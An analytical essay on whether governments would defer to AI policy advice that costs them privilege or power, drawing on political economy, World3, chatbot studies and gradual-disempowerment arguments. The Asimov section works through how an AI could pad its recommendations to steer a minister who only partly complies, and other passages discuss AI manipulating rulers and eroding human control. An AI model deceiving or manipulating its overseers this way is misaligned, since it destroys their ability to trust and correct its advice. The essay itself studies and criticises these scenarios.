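# Whether governments would follow an AI's policy advice when it costs them privilege or power

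## What it would mean for a government to defer to a machine

Governments routinely take advice from civil servants, scientists, economists and party strategists, and in the last few years from artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. They lose little by accepting most of this advice, but some of it would require a minister to give up money, votes, status or the right to decide, and that strains a government's respect for its advisers.

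A hypothetical finance minister's government has promised to cut the country's emissions and to protect its social sustainability, meaning a society's capacity to keep meeting its members' needs for income, housing, health and work fairly over time. She asks an AI system how to keep both promises, and it makes three recommendations. The first is to replace the two forms that households now send to two agencies for an insulation grant with a single form. The second is to end the fuel duty discount for haulage firms and spend the money on heating for poor households. The third is to let an independent body set the carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, which the minister now sets in every annual budget. The owners of haulage firms vote for her party and pay for a good part of its campaigns. People she trusts review the plan and find nothing wrong with it, and she must then decide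 whether to carry it out.

A government defers to an AI system when it does what the system recommends because the system recommends it, even when the government would otherwise have chosen differently.

### Four steps

A government can do four separate things with an AI system's advice: ask for it, follow it without losing privilege or power, follow it despite losing them, and give up the power to refuse it. People who talk of governments "handing over" to AI tend to treat these as one.

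A minister who reads an AI system's plan has consulted it, but she can still reject the plan. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business at all, and a government spokesperson said ministers were busy "making the final decisions". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when a choice depends on whose interests should count for more, AI systems should set out the trade-offs and identify winners and losers, but leave the choice to democratic institutions. A system that appeared to settle the matter by calculation would be engaged in "values laundering", hiding a choice about values behind apparent neutrality.

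Suppose an AI advises an official to adopt a single grant form. Two agencies complain, but households save an afternoon, and she can approve it between meetings without giving up any power or privilege. Her approval is almost no evidence of what she would do if following the AI's advice meant losing either.

The fuel discount is different because it is a privilege, an advantage that one group holds over others, and that group funds her party. Following advice to end it would mean giving up something she values. If she ends the discount because the system recommended it, she has deferred in the sense that matters to people who worry, or hope, that machines will come to steer governments.

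Today the minister can refuse any recommendation on the carbon tax by doing nothing, because an advisory body can recommend a rate but cannot set one. A rule or body is binding when its result takes effect unless someone openly acts to stop it. The new tax body would be binding if its rate took effect each year unless parliament voted it down. Governments rarely lose the power to refuse altogether, since the parliament that created the body could also abolish it, but refusing would take more effort and attract more publicity.

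In the hypothetical plan, people would sit on the tax body. The minister could go further and let the AI system's own figure take effect, though the law might not allow it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that Australia's Constitution may not let governments pass core functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee, because it presumes that governments delegate responsibilities to human beings.

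Governments need not take these steps in order. A minister about to leave office could set up the tax body without giving up anything herself, leaving the loss to her successor.

### Who would lose what

The plan threatens different people in different ways, and they may react differently. Leaders, meaning ministers and heads of government, depend on voters, donors and party colleagues, and this minister would lose some of each if the fuel discount ended. The tax body would also take away her autonomy, in this case her power to set the rate. A minister with that power can use it to win support, by lowering the rate in an election year or delaying a rise for a region whose members of parliament are wavering.

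Officials stay in their jobs when ministers lose office, so votes matter less to them. They hold rank, and discretion in how they interpret a rule or shape a draft. Rank can determine even an official's furniture. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Britain's most senior civil servant, recalled being shown to an office with six armchairs on her first day in 2000. The facilities team had mistaken her grade. By the end of her second day they had apologised and left her with four armless chairs.

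Discretion is the larger stake for officials. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) discusses the older idea of a "public service bargain", in which civil servants accept limits on their freedom to act in return for job security and little personal blame. AI could upset both sides of this bargain. Computer systems tend to move discretion from many officials to a few designers and data analysts. But an official who follows a system's output can also cite it when asked for reasons, much as officials now cite a procedure or a precedent. The same official therefore has a motive to resist the machine and a motive to use it to avoid blame, and it is not obvious which is stronger.

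Officials can also commit their ministers to decisions without the ministers' knowledge. Britain's Carltona principle, which Romeo traces to a 1943 Court of Appeal case, makes no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers. If an official in the fuel-duty team accepts an AI system's figure without checking it, the minister has legally made that decision.

Citizens can also lose privileges, such as cheap fuel or a subsidy, but the same policy affects them differently. Under a carbon tax, a haulier might pay more while a tenant in a cold flat gets a heating grant. Both would lose a little of their power as voters if control of the tax passed to a body they don't directly elect. Because leaders can lose their seats when voters lose out, much of a minister's fear about any plan comes from her own forecast of what the public will tolerate.

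### Why agreement proves little

Suppose that a year later the government has ended the discount and announces that it followed the AI system's advice. It may not have deferred to the system. The finance ministry may have wanted for a decade to end the discount because it needed the revenue, or the haulage firms may have switched their donations to the other party. In either case, the minister would have ended the discount without the advice.

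In a hypothetical case, a carbon tax stands at 40 euros a tonne, the system recommends 60, and the minister sets 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 euros towards the recommendation, so she looks fairly obedient. But if her draft budget already had 55 in it before she consulted the system, the advice had no effect. If the draft had 45, the advice may have moved her 10 of the 15 euros between her draft and the recommendation. Deference is the difference between what she did and what she would have done without the advice, which is hard for outsiders to measure because they seldom see the draft.

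When no draft shows what a leader planned before she was advised, advice that goes against her interests can help show whether she deferred to it. She is less likely to have already been planning something that would hurt her, so if she does it after being advised to, the advice probably influenced her. The loss has to fall on her or on people she needs. A minister might gladly end a tax break that benefits only the opposition's donors, even without advice.

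A government that makes a painful decision on an AI's advice isn't necessarily deferring to it. Creditors, courts or treaty partners may have forced the decision, or a minister who privately favoured an unpopular measure may have asked for advice she knew would support it, then blamed the adviser when people complained. A high acceptance rate can also mislead. A government that accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 may have refused the only five that would have reduced its power or privilege, so the rate means very little unless the recommendations are sorted by how much the government would lose by following them.

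### What governments do with AI now

AI systems in late 2026 can already do much of the work behind policy advice. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can search more text than a team of officials could read, compare policies and find patterns across large collections of documents. They also write fluently, and *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) rates drafting as perhaps their strongest skill in policymaking. AI agents can carry out a chain of tasks towards a goal, within set limits. The United Nations chose "From Digital Government to Agentic Government" as the theme of its digital government survey, released on 19 November 2026. According to Báo Mới's *Từ chính phủ số đến chính phủ AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the survey, agentic government is still an emerging idea that few would call common practice.

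Governments use AI far more for paperwork than for policy. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 of the organisation's mostly rich member countries. In 2023 and 2024, 35 of them used AI somewhere in government, 31 for internal processes, 27 in public services and only 13 to support policymaking. Use has very likely spread since. Individual officials seem to have moved faster than their institutions. In a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, reported by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026), over 70 percent said they use AI, and 18 percent said they think governments use it effectively. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a quarter of responding British civil servants save at least an hour a week with AI. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* puts the share at about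 half in the Treasury and the energy department, the kind of departments that would write our invented minister's briefings.

Some government uses of AI come close to decisions. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) drew on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, with British officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament. He reported that text from a language model had entered an act of parliament, and that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which sets their budgets. Using AI to analyse bids is still consulting it rather than deferring to it. Finding out whether any department lost money because of the analysis would require a record of how the Treasury viewed the bids before it saw the AI output, and that record is missing.

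Several Irish government departments have tried to limit reliance on AI by letting staff use it as an aid but forbidding them to generate official documents with it, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). The enterprise department tells staff that they are still "100 per cent responsible" for what they produce. A rule like this makes staff accountable for a document but can't determine how much of its reasoning came from the AI.

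### Supposing the advice is good

A minister who rejected an AI system's plan today could often honestly say that she cannot tell whether it is right. Tennison (2026), chair of a panel that advises the British government, wrote in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that public bodies find the outputs of language models hard to test, especially where they lack examples of questions answered well. Policy advice is even harder to grade. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real Romanian bills by comparing their reasoning with the official statements of reasons for those bills. This comparison measures how closely a model's reasoning matches that of a bill's promoters, not whether the bill was wise.

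This section assumes, for argument's sake, that the advice is good. It would bring the country closer to climate and social goals that the government has itself adopted, it is open about who would lose, and the minister has sufficient reason to believe all this. Ignorance then can't explain a refusal, and the remaining question is whether she will follow the advice when she would lose privilege or power by it. In practice, ignorance and unwillingness are hard to tell apart because people tend to find flaws in advice they dislike, a habit that researchers study as selective adherence. The assumption also leaves open whether an elected government *ought* to defer, even to excellent advice, which is a dispute about the right to rule.

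Few governments have yet received painful advice from an AI system in a form that outsiders can study, so the evidence comes mostly from human experts, such as the scientists who recommend fishing limits, and from fixed formulas, such as rules that cap a budget deficit. Much of this evidence should apply to AI, since a fisheries minister who cuts the catch loses votes in port towns whether a committee or a computer worked out the figure. But an AI adviser may not have the same influence on the government as a human expert or a formula.

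An AI adviser is in one way easier to ignore than a human expert, who can resign, give interviews and embarrass a minister who buries a report. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a society cannot hold an AI system responsible the way it holds people responsible, because the system's operators can instruct it to behave differently or delete what it has stored. Our minister could have her staff reword the question until the fuel discount dropped out of the plan, and no one would resign in protest. She could not change a formula written into statute so quietly.

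Other differences make obedience more likely. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that machine outputs can acquire authority from the rules and routines of the organisation that uses them, even if the system does not understand its role. Language models also carry values from their training and their makers' design choices. Users who take the output for neutral information may adopt those values without noticing, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). The official who is supposed to check the machine may also approve its proposals too quickly. Psychological research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, gives some support to that worry.

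Most governments would rent their AI adviser from a foreign company. Officials in France and Germany want Europe to rely as little as possible on Silicon Valley's models, and Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best of them has strengthened calls for this, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Foreign ownership gives governments a legitimate reason to refuse the advice, but they could also use it as an excuse to protect privileges. A minister who wanted to save the haulage discount could sincerely object that a foreign firm's software should not set her country's fuel tax, and an observer would struggle to tell which reason had moved her.

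## The view that leaders would refuse, because knowledge was never what was missing

People who expect leaders to refuse painful advice from AI usually argue from climate change, because governments have had good advice about it for decades and have followed only part of it. Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, makes this argument through an invented conversation in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026). By 2035, in his story, the world has spent $15 trillion on a superintelligence that seems able to solve any problem. Its makers ask it how humanity can live longer and more prosperous lives, and it tells them to decarbonise the world economy at once. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the plan since the early 2020s and that it is only reading their own research back to them "in a voice that cost you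 $15 trillion to hear". The plan takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year.

The makers have also made the job harder by burning more fossil fuel to power the machine's data centres, taking on hidden debts to pay for it, and waiting more than a decade. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem", which the technology companies and their supporters in government mistake for a lack of information.

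Friedman wrote both sides of this conversation, so it is no evidence of what a superintelligence would say. His machine has nothing new to offer because he gave it nothing new. "Willpower" is also an odd word for what goes on in a government. The haulage firms that fight to keep their fuel discount have plenty of willpower, and the minister who gives in to them may have calculated quite carefully what their donations are worth. A Project Syndicate commentary from early 2025 blames interests instead. Many of the technologies for reaching net-zero emissions already exist, it argues, and conflicting political, economic and financial interests hold up their use. In those terms the argument runs as follows:

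- Governments already know the main remedies.
- They do not apply them in full because some people would lose by them, and those people can block them.
- Better advice does not change who would lose, or how well those people can block.
- So governments will not follow better advice either.

The argument does not depend on the advice being flawed, so it would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a chatbot. It rests mainly on the claim that those who stand to lose from a policy would still lose if the advice were better, and economists worked out the reasons for believing this long before AI advisers existed.

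### Why the losers tend to win

Suppose the haulage discount costs 200 million euros a year, that 1,000 firms share it, and that 10 million households would share the money if it ended. Each firm stands to lose 200,000 euros a year, and each household stands to gain 20. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the firms have the advantage. A household that campaigns against the discount spends its own time and money, but it would get the same 20 euros if others campaigned instead, so nearly every household stays at home. In a small group, one member's share may be large enough to justify paying for a campaign alone. An AI system could give the minister all these figures, but only the firms would still be lobbying her.

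Elections add a problem of timing. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), William Nordhaus modelled a government that seeks re-election from voters who remember recent years better than earlier ones. It does best by accepting unemployment just after an election and stimulating the economy as the next one approaches. Among nine countries, Nordhaus found a marked pattern of this kind in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, and little sign of one in Australia, Britain, Canada or Japan, so short-sightedness varies between governments. The problem is worse for climate policy than for unemployment, because a carbon tax raises prices this year, which voters often resist, while most of the benefit to the climate arrives after the minister has retired. Some countries have set up climate advisory bodies partly for this reason.

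Governments also gain by letting other governments act. Suppose each of 20 identical countries can spend 100 on an emissions cut that prevents 400 of damage, shared equally, so that each country avoids 20. A country that cuts alone loses 80. If all 20 cut, each gains 300, but a country that does nothing while the other 19 cut gains 380. No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so each member has to be better off staying than leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett found that such a treaty can hold many members only when full cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway. Fisheries ministers who share a stock face a similar temptation to let others cut back when they set quotas.

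In this last case, an AI system that served only one country's interest might correctly advise it to leave emissions cuts to other countries. Cutting is sound advice for the hypothetical minister because her government has adopted the climate goal as its own.

Olson, Nordhaus and Barrett wrote about people, but their reasoning concerns what the person receiving the advice stands to gain or lose. It should therefore also hold when the adviser is an AI, unless the AI can change those gains and losses.

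### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 governments received advice, based on a computer model of the whole world, that would have required great sacrifices to follow. The Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, industrialists and officials, had commissioned the work from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its commentary on the results, the Club's executive committee complained that people pursued growth while blindly assuming that science and technology would remove the obstacles.

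*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) reported results from World3, a model linking population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources such as metal ores and oil. In the model, factories produce the equipment for more factories, so output grows exponentially. As mines and wells run down, industry has to use more of its capital to extract resources, leaving less for investment. Eventually investment is too low to replace what wears out, and industry shrinks, along with the farming and medicine that depend on it. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in how people behaved, this collapse came before 2100. In another run, the team held population constant from 1975 and changed nothing else. Industrial capital still grew until resources ran out, and industry collapsed suddenly.

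The team found policies that produced a lasting stable state in its "stabilised run". Births equalled deaths from 1975, industry stopped expanding in 1990, and each unit of output used a quarter of the resources and caused a quarter of the pollution it had in 1970. The economist Steve Keen, in a passage in P2P Foundation's *Stabilized Run to Global Equilibrium*, stresses that none of these policies was enough alone. Together they gave an average income about three times the world average of the time, or about half the American average, so equal shares would have cost Americans about half their income. When the team delayed the policies until 2000, the stable state no longer lasted.

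At least one senior politician took the advice seriously. Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, read the team's work before publication and wrote to the Commission's president in February 1972, proposing that Europe plan for lower material consumption per head. Mansholt became president that spring, but his fellow commissioner Raymond Barre defended growth, and the European Community continued to pursue it. Mansholt had less to lose than most politicians because he was in his last year at the Commission. By contrast, President Ronald Reagan told an American university audience in 1983 that there were no limits to growth because there were none to human intelligence.

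Governments had a reason to doubt the advice as well as a motive to reject it, so this is not a clear case for the refusal argument. Robert Solow objected in *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973) that the model had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Nordhaus examined World3's predecessor in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973) and found that modest changes to its assumptions produced quite different futures. A finance minister in 1973 could truthfully say that eminent economists thought the model was wrong, so her refusal would not show what she would have done had she believed it.

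Later data support World3 more than economists' criticisms would suggest, but less than its admirers sometimes claim. Early comparisons by the physicist Graham Turner found the closest match with a run that ended in collapse, as Gaya Herrington recounts in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). Herrington compared newer data with four runs of the model's 2004 version, which she describes in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*. The two best fits were a run that assumed more abundant resources and ended in collapse through pollution, and one that assumed rapid technical progress and ended in a milder decline. The run in which people deliberately limited growth fitted worst, which is roughly what one would expect if nobody had taken the advice to do so. But the four runs barely differ before 2020, so a good fit up to then is weak evidence about which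 future is likely.

Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's settings to match the record more closely and got the same rise and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. A summary of these comparisons on the website Resilience has industrial output starting to fall in the mid-2020s and population about ten years after that, so the first real test of the model is about now.

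The lessons of World3 apply only partly to AI advisers. People wrote every equation in World3, so critics could change one assumption at a time and publish the results. A language model's advice doesn't come from a comparable list of equations, which makes it harder to refute in detail but also easier to dismiss.

### Advice that changes the losses

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, made a modern version of Reagan's reply in *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024). He argued that human intelligence is expensive and artificial intelligence is cheap, so it makes sense to invest more in AI to solve problems as big as climate change. Sam Altman of OpenAI has gone further and listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects.

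Technology can reduce what people lose. By the International Renewable Energy Agency's figures, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, so giving up coal power would have cost citizens much more in 2010 than it would today. In the minister's case, cheap electric lorries would make the diesel discount worth less every year, until the haulage firms had little reason to defend it. Owners of coal mines lose more as solar power gets cheaper, but they lose it to competitors, so no minister has to take it from them. Friedman replies that there isn't enough time, and that even nuclear fusion could not reverse changes that warming has made self-sustaining. He may well be right about the deadline, but cheaper technology would still make each remaining decision easier, which the refusal argument doesn't account for.

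The argument overlooks another way that knowledge can matter. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a majority may reject a policy that would benefit a majority, because people do not know which side they will be on. Suppose a reform would make 60 of 100 voters 20 euros a month better off and the other 40 voters 20 euros worse off. Forty of the winners know who they are, but the other 20 cannot tell themselves apart from the 40 losers. Each of these 60 people has a one in three chance of gaining 20 euros and a two in three chance of losing 20, an expected loss of nearly 7 euros, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If an AI system could truthfully tell each of them how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40, even though nobody's gain or loss had changed.

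When a reform's total gains exceed its losses, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and an AI might be good at finding a bargain that both sides accept. Governments can already do this without AI. When Germany legislated in 2020 to close its coal power plants by 2038, it promised up to 40 billion euros to the coal regions and 4.35 billion to two lignite companies. Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that such bargains often fail because people in power cannot bind themselves to future payments. For example, haulage firms that gave up a discount in exchange for ten years of payments would have to trust the next two governments to keep paying. An AI could design the payments, but that would give the firms no more reason to believe the payments would continue.

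Friedman's own examples also count against a blanket prediction of refusal. He praises Singapore for its carbon tax, China for its power lines and for extending its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Uruguay for a grid that runs almost entirely on renewables. These governments had the same research as the United States, which fits his claim that knowledge isn't what separates governments that act from those that don't. But either some governments do act on costly advice, or these governments found it less costly than the United States did, and his argument doesn't show which.

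### Whether a machine would recommend anything painful

Friedman's oracle demands immediate decarbonisation, but the chatbots that officials use may give milder advice. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues tested four chatbots, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, for a 2025 study. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each asked every chatbot 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, collecting 1,512 answers. The chatbots mostly proposed small adjustments. Van der Ven was surprised at how often they recommended public awareness and education, which he says evidence has shown not to work. They held governments responsible far more often than businesses or investors, as he recounts in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, and they avoided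 ideas such as giving up endless economic growth.

Those chatbots are several generations old. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) ran a larger test in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asking models thousands of times for the best climate solution in a single sentence. They compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to be helpful and safe. The further training made answers narrower and more technical. The odds that a large trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a small base model, while social and political change and alternative economic systems nearly disappeared from the answers. But the leading companies' models recommended carbon pricing more than their predecessors did, and a carbon price is the sort of policy that loses ministers votes. One-sentence answers also leave little room for a second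 idea, so the test probably exaggerates how narrow a full briefing would be.

On poverty and homelessness, Peter and colleagues found that training made AI models favour retraining schemes and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) more, and reform of landlords' powers and of pensions less. Basic income is a substantial measure, but its cost is spread across taxpayers, whereas landlords are the kind of group that Olson expected to organise and fight. If that pattern holds more widely, AI may avoid recommending policies that threaten privilege, even if no one has told it to.

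In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German environmental survey to 31 AI models, and 19 of them showed more concern and awareness than the average German. But when asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models answered well below 300 euros, the German Environment Agency's estimate of the damage. Eleven said 100 euros or less, near the 73 euros that European carbon permits averaged in 2025. The researchers warn against reading much into these prices, because models handle large sums badly. The models' answers also changed when a user stated a profession, such as finance chief or environmental campaigner, so a minister who mentions her job may get a different briefing from the one a campaigner gets.

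Even advice with the right goal can leave out the politically painful steps. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares two policy briefs on fossil fuel subsidies, one by an expert and one by a small language model. The expert told governments to start with the most damaging fuels, especially coal, and to choose measures that would survive political shocks, while the model's brief advised them to "build public support". A minister could follow advice that vague for years without upsetting the haulage firms that benefit from the subsidies. This is one example from a weak model, and current systems write far better briefs.

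So a government that follows its AI adviser closely may never have faced the choice Friedman imagines. A fair test would need advice that specifies who loses and how much.

### Slow governments and unwilling ones

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on the machines' abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. The researchers treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask how trials and regulators could become faster without becoming careless.

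Some of this slowness is sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An official who insists on a trial before applying an AI system's plan to a whole country may be protecting the public rather than her own position.

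This moderate view predicts delay in carrying out the minister's plan, while Friedman's predicts refusal, and the two could look the same from outside for several years. Comparing parts of the plan could help tell them apart. Merging two agencies' grant forms may take years of work on their computer systems, while ending a fuel discount takes a few lines in a budget. If the government has merged the forms but kept the discount, slow organisations cannot be the reason the discount remains.

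## The view that governments would come to obey without deciding to

People who fear a gradual loss of human control think governments would lose power through thousands of decisions too dull to argue over, such as merging two grant forms on an AI system's advice. Officials would get used to signing what the system drafts. Their workload would make the habit hard to break, and breaking it would be risky while rival governments kept relying on AI. None of this would require an announcement like Albania's when it named an AI system a minister. By the time the system advised ending a privilege such as a fuel discount, a minister would still have the legal power to refuse but might no longer be able to do so in practice.

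### The emperor's secretaries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) takes its model of this process from imperial China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, accused his chief minister of treason, had him executed and abolished the office. The empire's paperwork then came directly to the emperor. One official counted 1,660 memorials, which were reports and petitions from officials, arriving in eight days of 1384. Later emperors came to rely on a few scholars of middling rank, the Grand Secretaries, who read each document and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could write a different answer, but he usually approved the slip. The dynasty's official historians wrote, "Whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves", and some senior secretaries came to dominate the government.

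Niu separates the right to decide, which the emperor kept, from the capacity to govern, which moved to the people who prepared his decisions. The same shift could happen gradually in a modern ministry, where more documents arrive than anyone can read and someone or something has to choose which ones reach the minister. At the Tang court, centuries before the Ming, eunuchs who carried messages for the emperor gained power by choosing which he saw first. A famine report that arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign could not affect the campaign. Software that searches a ministry's files for the most relevant documents makes a similar selection, and the minister does not see what it leaves out.

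The AI system then drafts a reply from the documents it found. The minister can approve the draft with a signature, but to replace it she has to go back to the record, work out an answer and write it up. Most days she signs, and she is usually right to, because most of the drafts are good. As they improve, she has less reason to check them.

Fear of blame adds to the pressure, because an official can defend herself by citing the system if she follows it, but not if she overrules it. Suppose wrongly overruling it would do 10 units of harm to her career and wrongly following it would do 2. If she is 60 percent sure that a draft is wrong, the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units from overruling it and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units from signing it. Overruling would be safer for her only if she were more than 83 percent sure that the draft was wrong.

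*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden University thesis on computers in policing and security, adds that people are often "persuaded in advance". They assume that good reasons for a computer's output exist somewhere in the data and that somebody could produce them on request, so they don't ask. Psychologists test a similar idea in experiments on automation bias.

### Sixty files a day

Part of the official's difficulty is a lack of time. Suppose she has 300 minutes a day to handle 60 files, each with a draft reply. Reading and signing a draft takes 2 minutes. Checking one properly, by opening the records and following the reasoning, takes another 30, and writing a replacement takes 120.

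Signing all 60 files takes 120 minutes, which leaves 180 minutes to check 6 of them, or 10 percent. If her managers notice that she copes and send her 90 files, she can check 4, or about 4 percent. At 150 files she has time only to sign. If the first draft she checks is wrong, checking and replacing it takes 150 minutes, which leaves time to check only one more that day. Suppose 3 of every 60 drafts are wrong and she picks files at random. At best she will catch about one of the nine bad drafts she receives every three days and sign the other eight.

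Niu would make AI drafts quicker to check and slower to sign. An AI system would have to log the documents it found and left out, with reasons, and attach a counter-argument to its draft. If this cut a check from 30 minutes to 15, the official could check 12 files a day. Niu would also force a pause before high-stakes approvals. A 10-minute pause on all 60 files would take 600 minutes, twice the time she has, so somebody would have to decide which files needed one. Organisations that compete on speed have little reason to slow down, so Niu expects such pauses to come mainly from regulation and the terms on which governments buy AI.

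The evidence that any of this already happens is thin. Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations score for online public services and a public database of AI failures. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. Niu suggests that digitised administrations deal with their failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that they may fail less often. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten countries, and it concerns how visible failures are rather than whether ministers obey AI.

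Two scandals come closer to what this view describes. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Case officers could in theory review each family's file, but in practice they found it hard to disregard the label. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. The scale of the injustice eventually led to a royal commission. People in both governments had the authority to stop these systems and for years did not. Because the errors harmed families and welfare recipients, the scandals are good evidence that officials will go along with a machine when other people bear the losses, but weak evidence that they would do so when they stand to lose something themselves.

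### Rivals who take the advice

A government that noticed its growing dependence might still be afraid to end it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states which keep people in charge of defence, economic planning and regulation will fall behind states that hand more of this work to AI. They expect those who resist this pressure to be replaced eventually by those who don't. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

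The same argument applies to good advice. If one of two equal economies followed an AI system's economic advice and grew by 2.5 percent a year while the other grew by 2 percent, it would be 16 percent larger after 30 years and could spend more on ships, laboratories and alliances. After one five-year term, though, the gap would be only about 2.5 percent, which few voters would notice, so a leader could ignore the advice for a whole career and leave the consequences to successors. Competition between parties works faster, because a party that takes better campaign advice than its opponents may be in office after the next election.

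The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024), thinks autocracies are more vulnerable to manipulation by AI than democracies. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in an autocracy it would have to win over "just a single paranoid individual". Roman emperors and Soviet leaders had most to fear from their own subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets, and Harari thinks an autocrat who gave AI too much power could become a puppet in the same way. In remarks transcribed in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says one thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

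Kulveit and colleagues give a reason governments might come to obey AI without deciding to. Unlike officials, AI systems that stay under control don't build power bases of their own, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction, which strongly recommends them to a ruler who fears his subordinates. Ming emperors may have found their Grand Secretaries reassuring for a similar reason, since they ranked well below ministers.

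Harari is worried about manipulation, and his argument is less convincing for honest advice that would reduce a ruler's privilege or power. An autocrat who can adopt a climate plan without anyone's consent can also drop it, and he may do so the first time it threatens his brother's oil company. Harari may also overestimate the protection that democracies enjoy. Congress, the courts and the press are separate obstacles only if their staff think independently, and they may all be consulting the same few AI models.

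### Asimov's Machines

In his short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Isaac Asimov imagined a world in which this process was complete. According to Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026), the story takes place in 2052, when supercomputers known as the Machines manage the world economy and have eliminated famine and unemployment. But small problems have appeared, such as a steel surplus and a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects a group of powerful businessmen of ignoring the Machines' answers, because the Machines cannot enforce them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience makes no difference. She guesses that each time an executive departs from an answer, the Machine adds this to its data and adjusts its next answer just enough to bring about the right result anyway.

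Suppose the hypothetical minister always goes three quarters of the way to whatever the system recommends, as she did when it recommended raising the carbon tax from 40 euros a tonne to 60 and she stopped at 55. A system that had learned her habit would recommend about 67 euros to get a tax of 60. She would set the tax at about 60 and believe that she had stood up to it.

The method works only on people who resist partly and predictably. If she went halfway to the recommended figure, the system would have to recommend 80 euros, and if she went a tenth of the way, 240. No number would work if she refused to move at all, as a minister determined to keep the fuel discount would. The padded figure would also be dishonest advice, and if she found out, she would have good reason to trust the next one less.

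Asimov's Machines have a second method, which relies on their control of the economy rather than on advice. They make their opponents lose a factory or a senior post, never hurting anyone more than necessary. A government's AI adviser would not have that control unless the government had already handed it over.

### Losses that people notice

Drift explains well how governments might lose things that nobody is defending, but privileges usually have defenders. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike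 in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

The haulage firms would be much harder to ignore than the Luddites were, because they already have direct access to the minister. An official who can check only 6 of the 60 files a day would probably miss the ones that matter if she had to pick at random, but the firms would tell her which 6 to read. Habit would also protect the system less once the firms objected. On Weggemans's account, a computer has authority only while people accept its output without argument or force, and a minister who is about to lose her donors will want to dispute it.

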